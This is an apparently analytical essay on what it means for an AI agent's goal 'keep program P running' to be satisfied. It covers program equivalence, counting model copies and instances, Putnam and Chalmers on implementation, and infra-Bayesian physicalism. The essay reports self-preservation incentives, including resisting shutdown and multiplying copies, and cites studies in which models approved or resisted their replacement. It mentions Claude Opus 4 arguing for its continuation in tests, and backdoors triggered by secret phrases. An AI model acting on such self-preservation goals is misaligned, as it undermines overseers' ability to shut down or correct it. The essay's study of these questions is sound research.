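The theorem allows partial methods. A checker may return "same" for some pairs of programs, "different" for others and "unknown" for the rest, and a programmer can often prove that a particular rewrite is correct. If both programs always finish, a computer that tries one input after another will eventually find any difference between them, but it will search forever if there is none.

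If both the inputs and the running time are limited, a computer can check whether two programs always give the same output by running both on every input. Limiting the inputs alone isn't enough, because a program that hasn't answered yet might still do so. Inputs of exactly 32 bits give about 4.3 billion cases, which take about 72 minutes to check at a million comparisons a second. For 64 bits, the same test takes about 585,000 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs that are only ten tokens long.

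In practice, engineers test a sample of inputs. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random produce no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that the two programs differ on less than about 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way. But this test gives little protection against a deliberate difference. A fine-tuned model that behaves differently only when its input contains a secret phrase would almost certainly pass.

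*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that language models choose their output partly at random. Two runs of the same weights can give different answers to the same question, so "the same function" has to mean the same probability for each possible answer. Even those probabilities can shift slightly with rounding errors in the hardware, so the designer needs some tolerance. The designer might count a program as P if it differs from P on at most 1% of inputs. Engineers would then have to compare every new version with the original P. If they compared each version only with its predecessor, fifty versions in a row could pass, and the last could differ from P on half of all inputs.

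### One copy, this copy or many copies

Even with a settled criterion, the phrase "P keeps running" can mean several things once there is more than one copy. Let N_t be the number of copies of P running at time *t*. Three possible goals are

$$U_{\text{this}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{the original process runs at every } t \le T]$$

$$U_{\text{any}} = \mathbb{1}[N_t \ge 1 \text{ at every } t \le T] \qquad U_{\text{many}} = N_T$$

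Suppose only the original process is running and nobody can copy or restart it. Then N_T is 1 if that process runs without a break until T, and 0 if it stops before then. All three utilities are equal in every outcome, so agents with these goals would rank their options identically. Nobody could tell from their choices in this period which goal each had.

Once copying is possible, the best action can depend on which goal the agent has. Suppose the agent has three options. It can protect the original server better, which gives P a 0.98 chance of lasting until T. It can leave the original with a 0.95 chance and start a second copy on an independent server with the same chance. Or it can start nine more copies on the original server. The extra load would lower that server's chance to 0.90, and all ten copies would last or fail together.

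| Option | Chance that this copy lasts | Chance that at least one copy lasts | Expected number of copies at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the original server | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Add one copy on an independent server | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 1.90 |
| Add nine copies on the same server | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.00 |

Each goal favours a different option and leads to a different attitude to shutdown. An agent that wants this copy to run has a reason to resist being switched off, however many other copies there are. An agent that wants at least one copy to run loses little from being switched off if another copy is running on a reliable server. An agent that wants as many copies as possible always has a reason to start another, since its utility function has no upper limit.

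Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested something close to this distinction. They fine-tuned versions of five open-weight language models on short dialogues that defined the model's "I". For some versions, "I" meant the weights, and the model would end when those weights no longer existed anywhere. For others, "I" meant one running process, and another process with the same context would be a different individual. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. They then asked each version whether it approved of a plan to shut down its deployment and give the work to an identical one. Versions trained to identify with their weights approved in 74% of responses on average, compared with 11% for those trained to identify with the running process. When the replacement was an unrelated model, approval from the first group fell to 18%.

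So a statement about identity was enough to change what the models chose, at least in hypothetical, forced-choice questions. There is weaker evidence that it also makes models favor having more copies of themselves. The versions that identified with their weights approved a useless extra copy of themselves in 53% of responses, against 15% for the untrained models. But they also approved a useless copy of an unrelated deployment in 29%, against 0%, so much of the increase was a general willingness to approve copying. No model had tools or access to its own weights, so Hao and Ho measured whether models approved a proposal, not whether they would try to carry one out.

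### Weights, instances, conversations and characters

It is hard to say even how many programs are running when a company uses a current language model. The company loads one set of weights onto processors in several data centres. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a single processor can handle many conversations in parallel, while successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. If P is defined as "the model", that could mean the weights, the hardware that runs them, a conversation or the character that appears in it.

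In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the idea that users talk to the model itself, because the model is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one context to the next. These are objections to treating the model as a mind, and P doesn't have to be a mind. A designer can choose the weights as P and say that P is running whenever some processor applies them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out experience, but the goal about P requires only the mechanics.

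If P is defined as one processor's run of the model, it is easy to locate, but it covers an arbitrary share of the work. That run includes parts of many conversations and perhaps no complete one.

If P is a conversation, whether it persists depends on what passes from one step to the next. Jonathan Birch thinks too little passes for anyone to be there throughout. He compares the conversation to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, each with the previous doctor's notes. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* argues against him that the comparison would hold only if every doctor had the same brain state and the same history of experience. It also borrows an analogy from Chalmers, that an online shopping cart is real although no single machine holds it.

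Beckmann and Butlin think that a model passes more than notes from one step to the next. As it processes each token, it stores intermediate results in a cache and uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information concerns plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the line.

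Whether the process continues depends on what happens to the cache. If the company switches to a different model halfway through, the new model can't use the old cache, so it has to build its own from the transcript and might aim for "habit" instead. Chalmers would still count a single thread of conversation, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would count two successive minds. If the same model moves to another server, operators usually rebuild the cache from the transcript too, but the result is almost identical to the original. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this is one interrupted instance, as the looser process criterion implies, or a series of new ones, as the strict criterion implies.

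A conversation also stops whenever the user stops to think. Between messages there may be a transcript on a disk and no computation at all, so a conversation can hardly satisfy a goal that requires P to run at every moment. The designer could allow gaps:

$$U_g = \mathbb{1}[\text{no gap in the running of P before } T \text{ is longer than } g]$$

An ordinary server that switches between programs needs a *g* of a fraction of a second, while a conversation may need a *g* of days. Nothing in the code or hardware determines the right value.

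The remaining candidate is the character, such as the helpful assistant that a company trains its model to play. Birch regards such characters as projections by the user, while Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that they could be real and have minds. Characters are difficult to use in the goal about P because they can come and go while the weights stay the same, for instance when a user talks the model out of its usual role. A character can also disappear through an approved change. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which models fine-tuned on insecure computer code became broadly malicious on unrelated subjects. Such a model could still be P by descent, but the old character would be gone.

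An agent might instead look for the character in the model's internal activity. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Lu and colleagues, who recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost". Four directions of variation accounted for 70% of the differences between roles in one model, but in another it took 19. The main direction, which separates the usual assistant from other characters, was similar in all three models. Some of the other directions differed between models, so a definition of P based on them may not carry over to a new model.

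Lawyers also have to count AI systems, but for a different purpose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes thin identity, which connects a system's actions to a responsible person, from thick identity, which connects them to an agent with stable and coherent goals. In its example, Claude starts 17 instances and delegates work to other companies' models. A court looking for a person to hold liable may not care whether the 17 instances are one program or many, but an agent that has to keep P running can't choose what to protect until someone has decided which they are.

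### Preserving the weights of retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement, and turned to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic also wants to limit the harm to users and researchers who rely on old models, and possibly to the models themselves. It still retires old models because the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments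 for Claude Opus 3*.

Preserving weights does not keep a program running. If P is a set of weights, the stored file is P under the code criterion, but U is 0 if the last process using the file stops before T. A model that identifies with its weights in Hao and Ho's sense would not have ended, since their definition requires only that the weights exist somewhere. Preserving the weights serves a different goal, which is being able to run P again. That goal also depends on suitable hardware, software that loads the weights, and someone willing to start P. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models public again at some point, but it sets no date.

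A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, perhaps once a month. The computation would cost very little, although installing the software might cost more. Monthly restarts would satisfy a goal that tolerates gaps of up to a month.

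## When a physical system counts as running a program

A designer who has settled which program counts as P must still say when a physical object is running it. A program consists of states and rules for moving between them, while a server is matter with voltages and temperatures. Philosophers call the relation between the two implementation. An early and influential definition, the simple mapping account, requires only a way to match the object's states with the program's. *Computation in Context* (2024) expresses this as an isomorphism, or sameness of structure. We group the object's detailed states into types and label each type with a state of the program. The object implements the program if the labels then follow one another as the program's rules require.

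Let *x* with index *t* be the object's physical state at step *t*, let *f* be the labelling, and let δ be the rule that takes each state of the program to the next. The account requires

$$f(x_{t+1}) = \delta(f(x_t)) \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ that actually occurs}$$

For a server, *f* might label a memory cell 1 if its voltage is above some level and 0 if it is below. But the definition allows any other labelling.

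### The rock and the wall

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through four states, r1 to r4, each a degree warmer than the last. If we label r1 and r3 as A, and r2 and r4 as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so it implements the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses almost the same example.

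In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam extended this to every program that has a finite number of states and takes no input. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. He divides seven minutes of a rock's history into seven intervals and labels all the rock's states in each interval with the state the program should be in at that point. The assumption prevents conflicts between labels. If the rock were in the same total state at 12:01 and 12:04 but the program were in different states, one physical state would need two labels.

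Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim in less detail. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program.

If this is right, U is useless as a goal, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer any action to any other. Some object is running P under some labelling at every moment until T, so U is 1 in every outcome. In the power-supply example, leaving the server alone had an expected utility of about 0.31. Under the simple mapping account, leaving it alone and wiping the disk both have an expected utility of 1.

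A partial repair of the definition could be even worse, because if it still admits some object that is easier to preserve than a server, the agent has a reason to build that object and let the server fail. A designer should therefore judge each repair by the object that is easiest to preserve among those it still admits.

Searle thought a tighter definition could probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s are never part of the physics, because an observer has to assign them. This matters less for P than for Searle's question, which was whether brains are computers independently of anyone's interpretation. A designer can supply an interpretation by writing the labelling for today's server into the goal. But P may later move to hardware the designer has never seen, so the goal needs a general rule for which labellings are acceptable.

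One such rule is to fix the labels in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam's labels are illegitimate because he constructs them after the fact, to fit a computation he has already chosen. This rule excludes a rock whose temperature nobody can predict, but not a clock, because anyone can label tomorrow's clock positions today.

### Transitions that never happen

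Chalmers finds a different fault in Putnam's construction, which is that it covers only what the rock happened to do. A program's rules say what would follow from any of its states, and on any input, including those that never come up. This suggests a stronger requirement:

$$f(F(x, i)) = \delta(f(x), f(i)) \quad \text{for every labelled state } x \text{ and every input } i$$

Here *F*(*x*, *i*) is the state that the object would reliably enter from *x* on input *i*. Every program state must also correspond to at least one physical state.

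The warming rock fails this test. If someone put it in state r1 in the evening, it would cool down instead of moving to r2. Putnam's labelling also leaves out any part of the program that the run did not reach.

But Chalmers shows that very simple objects still pass. Suppose the program also has states C and D, which alternate with each other and which this run never reaches. A reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can implement this program. When the dial is at 1, we label successive clock positions A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, we label the same positions C, D, C, D. However someone sets the dial and clock, the next label will be correct. By the same method, a clock and a dial can implement any finite program without inputs, and Chalmers notes that marks on a rock can serve as the dial. If P takes no inputs, an agent with this criterion could meet its goal by locking a good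 clock and dial in a vault and ignoring the server.

Programs with inputs are harder to imitate because their next state depends on the input, while a clock moves to the same next position whatever the input. Putnam accepted that an object without the right inputs and outputs can't implement such a program, so a rock can't implement a P that answers requests over a network.

An object can have the right inputs and outputs and still be wrongly counted as running a program. Chalmers compares a program that outputs 0 for every number with one that goes through a long calculation to check whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Suppose a machine runs the simple program and also keeps a log of its inputs. Each possible log determines which state the prime-checker would be in after those inputs, so we can label the log with that state. (A dial covers any states that no input leads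 to.) The labels follow the prime-checker's rules for every possible input, though the machine never divides one number by another. A designer who has adopted the function criterion for P may not mind, since the two programs compute the same function, but one who cares how P reaches its answers will want to rule out using the log this way.

Some critics think that transitions that never happen should not matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the sequence of states the program actually goes through. Chalmers grants that Putnam's rock reproduces a trace but denies that this is enough. He writes that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system. He also mentions a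 puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who thought that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could not remove its conscious experience.

The same puzzle arises for P if an engineer deletes an error-handling routine that P would never have called before T. P takes the same steps as before, but the server is no longer running P as written. This strict verdict seems right, because the routine was there for situations nobody expected. A designer who required only the right trace would again have to count the rock as running P.

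### Separate parts for separate variables

The clock and the log pass because each label applies to the state of the whole object. Most programs have states with many parts, such as variables or cells of memory. Chalmers therefore describes programs as combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. Each component must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations that someone sets up by hand.

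A two-digit binary counter shows what this adds. It goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then starts again. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes only when the right digit is 1. To find this counter in the rock, we would have to assign one half of the rock to each digit. The left half would have to change its label when the right half was at 1 and keep it when the right half was at 0, even if someone had just heated one half separately. The rock fails because the sun warms both halves whatever their labels are. A mechanical counter with two wheels passes, as it should, because its left wheel moves only when the right one completes a turn.

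For large programs the requirement is very strict. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, considers a program with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each one constrains what the physical system must do next. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets all the constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

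This calculation assumes a fixed labelling, but someone who wants to find P in a wall can try as many labellings as they like. The separate regions limit how much this helps. With three regions of ten physical states each, there are only 30 labels to choose, but they must give the right result for all 1,000 combinations of states. Each extra region adds ten labels and multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

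Chalmers found one kind of false implementation that still passes. Imagine a system with three regions, each of which copies the contents of all three regions, together with the latest input, at every step. Each region then holds a record of everything that has happened, so we can give it whatever label the program needs. But the system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No agent could use it as an easier substitute for a server. Chalmers still wanted a definition that rules it out, but left the exact condition as an open problem.

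Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that repaired theories of this kind are still consistent with a weaker version of Putnam's and Searle's result. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement many programs at once, as the computer on his desk did when it ran a text editor and a clock program together. This is not a problem for the goal about P, so long as ordinary objects rarely implement P.

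The requirement of separate regions also excludes some real computers. A server with virtual memory moves a variable from place to place and keeps a pointer to its current location, so the variable has no region of its own. Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition, in which the server implements a more complex program that includes the pointers, and that program bears a suitable mathematical relation to P. Under this definition the server counts as running P, but if the relation is too loose, so does the rock. The designer therefore has to limit how much of the computation can be built into the labelling.

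### Simple and cheap labellings

To label the rock as running P, someone must know which state P would be in at each moment. Examining the rock doesn't reveal this, so the labeller has to run P to find out. When a server runs P, the labeller can read P's state from the server's memory.

One way to use this difference is to require a simple labelling. In a 2019 proposal cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millhouse favours the mapping from physical to computational descriptions that the shortest program can carry out.

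Length alone is a weak test for short programs. The rock's labelling can consist of P's own code and an instruction to run it one step for each degree the rock has warmed, rather than a table with an entry for every moment. This labelling is longer than the server's by roughly the length of P, however long the run lasts. If P takes up a megabyte, the difference is about 8 million bits, and a limit on length can easily separate the two. But for the program that alternates between A and B, the rock's labelling only has to assign A to odd-numbered states and B to even-numbered ones, which a limit on length could hardly exclude.

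A limit on computing time better distinguishes the server from the rock. After a billion steps of P, the rock's labelling takes about a billion steps to compute, while the server's labelling still only requires reading each memory cell once. The designer could require that the time needed to read P's state not grow with the length of the run. For most complicated programs, this requirement excludes the rock, the clock, the log of inputs and the system that triples in size, because in each case the labeller has to work out P's history.

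The clock still counts as running P if P's later states can be worked out without going through every step. For example, if P only counts its own steps, its state after a billion steps is the number one billion, which anyone can read off a clock. Perhaps the clock really is running P in that case.

The result also depends on how the labeller describes the object. A labelling that takes little computation from a list of voltages may take much more from the positions of all the particles. The bridge transform, an operation in infra-Bayesian physicalism, instead uses an agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics to derive which programs the universe runs.

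### States that do some work

Other repairs set conditions on what the labelled states are like and what they do. Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that physical states with the same label must be physically similar, which excludes the arbitrary groupings in Putnam's proof. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings.

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account (2024) gives a more precise condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its label does. The rock fails because a thermometer reading in state r3 shows that it has reached its second A, which the label A alone doesn't show. The clock usually fails for the same reason, and so does the log, which records every past input.

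The clock can meet this condition if P never returns to the same state, because each label then covers only one clock position, and knowing the position adds no information beyond the label. In that case, the account can exclude the clock only through another of its conditions, that every variable in P has its own physical states in some subsystem.

According to the mechanistic account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing, which excludes rocks and hurricanes. *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, a commentary on the robust mapping account, questions whether the mechanistic account is still necessary. For the goal about P, the mechanistic account's weak point is the notion of a function, because if an agent builds a clock with a dial in order to satisfy the criterion, the parts arguably have the function of running P.

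Under the semantic account, only states that represent something count as computational. This excludes the rock if what its states represent is an objective fact, but not if anyone can decide what they represent. The account could also exclude P, if P only rearranges meaningless letters.

A designer could require that the rules hold for every input, that P's variables have separate parts or pointers to them, and that P's state stays easy to read. Together, these requirements exclude all the trivial cases above, except those involving programs so simple that a clock arguably does run them.

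### Encrypted programs and clerks with paper

Suppose P runs under homomorphic encryption, a technique that lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. P's memory looks like random noise to anyone without the key, but the owner can use the key to read P's state at any step. If the labelling may include the key, it is short and easy to compute, so P counts as running.

An agent without the key could not find this labelling, but that is a limit on what the agent knows. If the owner lost the last copy of the key, nothing on the server would change, so U would still be 1, although nobody could ever use P's results. A designer who wants usable results has to add that requirement to the goal.

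The criterion has to limit the length of the key. In a one-time pad, the key is as long as the data, and for any two pieces of data of the same length, some key turns one into the other. A long enough key can therefore decrypt the random motion of molecules in a rock into the full history of P. Requiring the key to be much shorter than the history it decodes rules out the rock but still counts the encrypted server as running P.

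Suppose that clerks carry out P's rules by hand and keep each variable on its own sheet of paper. This system passes all the tests in the combination above, because a different input would have led the clerks to write different marks, each variable has its own sheet, and anyone who can read the sheets can label them. Chalmers makes a similar point about Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person follows a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese. He argues that the marks on paper have their own causal organisation, distinct from that of the person's brain. He also expects a second mind to accompany the marks, which Searle denies, but a system can run P without having a mind.

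P would then depend on the clerks' willingness to work, much as P on a server depends on the power company. The clerks would not be running P if they merely copied out the record of an earlier run, because changing the input would not change what they wrote.

### Slow running and errors

The tests do not mention speed. If P normally performs a billion steps a second, a machine that performs one step a year will take a billion years to do one second's work, but it passes every test. A single clerk who takes ten seconds over each step would need about 317 years. An agent with the goal U would have a reason to slow P down if that reduced wear on the hardware. A better theory of implementation would not rule this out, because the slow machine does carry out P's steps, so the designer has to choose a minimum speed.

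A machine that performs one step a year is also hard to distinguish from a fast machine that an operator pauses between steps. The designer can therefore extend the earlier goal, which tolerated gaps of up to *g*, to cover slow running as well:

$$U_{s,g} = \mathbb{1}[\text{P completes at least } s \text{ steps in every period of length } g \text{ before } T]$$

The right value of *s*, like that of *g*, depends on what P is for. A program that controls a car's brakes has to run much faster than one that updates an archive.

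The designer must also choose how high an error rate to allow. Suppose a machine follows P except for random errors in 1% of its steps. On a strict reading of Chalmers's definition, this machine does not implement P, because its transitions are not fully reliable. But no real server is fully reliable, so the criterion must allow some errors.

Errors do more harm when they affect later steps. If P keeps a running total, one error can make all the later totals wrong, and the chance of avoiding any error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, over 100 steps and about 0.00004 over 1,000. If P reads a thermometer again at each step and switches a heater on or off, it will be right 99% of the time for as long as it runs. Engineers could also have the system perform each step three times and take the majority result, which reduces the error rate to about 0.03% if the errors are independent.

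Theories of implementation differ on how to describe a faulty step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a malfunctioning computer counts as computing some other function under the causal account. Under the mechanistic account, it has failed to compute the function it was supposed to. The mechanistic description is closer to how engineers talk, but it doesn't determine how many failures P can have before it has stopped running.

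Chalmers notes that his definition extends to probabilistic automata, programs whose rules involve chance. The faulty machine is then a perfect implementation of a program that makes random errors in 1% of its steps. Whether that program counts as P depends on the same kind of tolerance that the function criterion needs for modified versions of P. The designer can't make the tolerance too generous. A tossed coin agrees with the alternating program's next state half the time, so a criterion that allowed errors in 50% of steps would count the coin as running the program.

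## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: deriving which programs the universe runs

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that determines which programs the universe runs without a labelling of physical states. Kosoy explained it informally in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, saying that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. If P's next output were 1 instead of 0, some voltages in the server's memory would change, but a rock in the morning sun would warm up exactly as before, so the server runs P and the rock does not.

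Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for embedded agents. A Cartesian agent has to predict its own inputs, so besides the laws of physics it needs a bridge rule, which translates between, say, quantum fields and the pixels of its camera. Kosoy objects that bridge rules are very complex and that an agent with such rules takes strange hypotheses seriously. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels go black. This is simple to describe in pixels, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it happens is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. In terms of particles, the same hypothesis is far more complex, because describing it requires specifying one camera among everything else in the universe. A physicalist agent describes the world without reference to its own inputs, and then looks for where its code runs.

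### Answer tables and physical states

A hypothesis in this theory covers both mathematics and physics. For the mathematics, take a finite set R of programs, each of which outputs a symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. An answer table lists one output for every program in R, and Γ is the set of all such tables:

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

With two programs that each output one bit, Γ contains the four tables 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. The tables assign an output even to programs that never finish. Kosoy says this is harmless because the agent will never get evidence about those entries.

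Each hypothesis has its own set Φ of possible physical states or complete histories of the world. One hypothesis might describe the server in terms of voltages and another in terms of quantum fields. The set Γ is the same for both, so Kosoy and Appel define an agent's goals on Γ and not on Φ.

The hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. For example, it could link P's output to a lamp on the server that lights up if P outputs 1 and stays dark if P outputs 0. Θ is a set of probability distributions with no weights among them, rather than the usual single distribution, so it can represent Knightian uncertainty about P's output. The agent judges each option by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. For technical reasons, the set also contains "contributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and if it contains one contribution, it also contains every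 smaller one.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel then add a third item, α, the set of answer tables that the physical facts leave open. If all the tables in α agree on a program's output, the physical facts fix that output, and the universe runs the program. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. If the universe did not run this calculation, nothing physical would depend on its result. Nobody would have typed it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

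The physical facts can also determine how programs' outputs are related without determining the outputs themselves. Suppose a lamp lights up only if two programs, which each output one bit, have the same output, and the lamp is on. The set α is then {00, 11}. Neither program counts as running, but a third program that compares their outputs does.

The bridge transform takes a belief Θ about answer tables and physical states, and produces a belief Br(Θ) that also covers α. Let *y* be the correct table and *x* the physical state. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

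$$\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \{(y,\alpha,x) : y \in \alpha\}$$

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\big(\chi_{y\in\alpha}\,(s\times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\big) \in \Theta \quad \text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The upper condition means that the physical facts never rule out the correct table. The lower one is a test with four steps:

1. Choose any rule *s* that replaces each answer table with a table, which may be the same one.
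2. Apply *s* to the correct table in every case to which θ gives some probability, and leave α and *x* as they are.
3. Delete the probability of every case in which the new table is not in α.
4. Ignore α, and check that the remaining probabilities form a contribution in Θ.

If the physical facts are compatible with several answer tables, any of them could be correct without contradicting the agent's belief about how mathematics and physics are connected.

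Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that always shows the output correctly, lit for 1 and dark for 0. Suppose the lamp is dark. The physical facts can't leave both outputs open, because the rule that replaces 0 with 1 would then give an output of 1 with a dark lamp, which Θ excludes. If α contains only 0, the same rule produces a case that step 3 deletes, so this α passes the test. The program therefore runs. If someone cuts the lamp's wire, so that it stays dark whatever the output, the set with both outputs also passes, and the agent can no longer be sure that the program runs.

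### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

Suppose the wire is cut and an agent with ordinary probabilities gives each output a probability of 0.5. Nothing in its description of the world depends on the output, so it should at least allow that the program isn't running. But if the physical facts left both outputs open, the rule that replaces every output with 0 would raise the probability of 0 to 1, which contradicts the agent's belief that it is 0.5. The only complete distribution that passes the test is one in which the program certainly runs.

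The same argument applies to every program and any single probability distribution, so an agent with ordinary probabilities would conclude that the universe runs every program. Under Knightian uncertainty, Θ contains distributions that give output 0 any probability from 0 to 1, so raising that probability to 1 doesn't contradict the agent's beliefs.

A related problem remains when the agent already knows the output. If P prints 5 and Θ includes that fact, every answer table that Θ allows contains that 5, and P counts as running even if the server is off. Kosoy remarks that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. She and Appel discuss whether this makes running subjective, since it seems to depend on what the agent knows. They tentatively reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so its knowledge of the output is itself a physical record of the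 output. That may well be right, but then the theory's test is whether a result has left a trace somewhere, which is a weaker condition than a process being under way.

### A program with one bit of output

The theory gives probabilities when the physical evidence is imperfect. Suppose the lamp is faulty. If the program's output is 0, the lamp is dark with probability 0.8 and lit with probability 0.2. If the output is 1, the lamp is dark with probability 0.3 and lit with probability 0.7. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output.

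Let *m*(dark) be the probability that the program does not run and the lamp is dark, and define *m*(lit) in the same way. If the program does not run, both outputs remain open, so we can replace every output with 0. The result must fit within the distribution for output 0, so *m*(dark) can be at most 0.8 and *m*(lit) at most 0.2. Replacing every output with 1 gives limits of 0.3 and 0.7. Both pairs of limits apply, and therefore

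$$\Pr(\text{not run}) \le \min(0.8,\,0.3) + \min(0.2,\,0.7) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$$

This overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ:

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8-0.3| + |0.2-0.7|\big) = 0.5$$

We can also describe the faulty lamp as a mixture. Half the time it ignores the program and is dark with probability 0.6 and lit with probability 0.4. The other half of the time it shows the output correctly:

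$$(0.8,\,0.2) = 0.5\,(0.6,\,0.4) + 0.5\,(1,\,0) \qquad (0.3,\,0.7) = 0.5\,(0.6,\,0.4) + 0.5\,(0,\,1)$$

If the two distributions were identical, the distance would be 0, and the program might not be running. If they did not overlap, the distance would be 1, and the program would certainly be running.

The figure of 0.5 depends on what the agent includes in Φ, which here is only the lamp. A faulty lamp gives little reason to doubt that the server runs the program. If Φ also included the memory cell where the program stores its output, and that cell were reliable, the distributions would no longer overlap.

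### Why the agent can never rule a program out

The 0.5 is only a lower limit. The theory never gives an upper limit below 1, because a set α that contains only the correct table always passes the test. The transform therefore always allows distributions in which the program runs with probability 1. The probability that the program runs is between 0.5 and 1, or between 0 and 1 if the lamp's wire is cut.

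A small version of the encrypted server illustrates Kosoy and Appel's reason for this. Suppose a machine scrambles a program's one-bit output with a random one-bit key. If the key is 0, the machine stores the output unchanged, and if the key is 1, it stores the opposite. An agent whose description includes only the stored bit gives it even odds of being 0 or 1, whatever the output is. The distance is 0, so as far as the agent can tell, the program might not be running. Now suppose the description also includes the key, while the machine stays the same. If the output is 0, the key and the stored bit are always equal, and if the output is 1, they always differ. The distance is now 1, so the program certainly runs.

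Adding detail can increase the distance between the two distributions but never reduce it, because any difference in a coarse description remains in a finer one. Kosoy and Appel want a finer description to narrow the agent's earlier beliefs, not overturn them. So the coarse description must leave open the possibility that the program is running. An agent also cannot know that it has reached the finest level of detail. Kosoy told Filan that, as far as such an agent can tell, there might be some structure below quantum fields that encodes a lot of suffering people.

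Averaging can hide a program in the same way. Suppose one hypothesis says that the lamp shows the program's output, and an equally likely one says that it shows the opposite. The program runs under both. If the agent averaged the two hypotheses first, it could end up with a lamp that had even odds of being lit for either output, and the connection would disappear. The theory therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states and only then averages:

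$$\mathrm{Br}(\text{prior}) = \sum_i \zeta(i)\; \mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Here ζ(*i*) is the prior probability of hypothesis *i*, and pr is the step that drops the physical states. This step also makes it possible to combine hypotheses that describe the world in completely different terms.

### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent locates itself using its own source code, G, a program that takes the history of the agent's actions and observations and returns its next action. A program can obtain its own code through a standard technique called quining, but AIXI can't, because it is not computable and so has no finite code. Kosoy's example is an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers G with a red room as the latest observation and two possible outputs, lifting its left hand or lifting its right. If the hypothesis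 implies that the physical world would differ between the two cases, it also implies that the universe runs G on that input. In the theory, this means that the agent sees a red room.

A history counts as experienced if the physical facts fix the agent's action at every step of it, and those are the actions in the history. A selfish agent cares only about its own history, and has a loss L(*d*) for each complete history *d* up to some fixed time limit. Kosoy and Appel turn this into a loss that depends on which programs run:

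$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{h \in X_{y\alpha}} \; \max_{d \,\sqsupseteq\, h} L(d)$$

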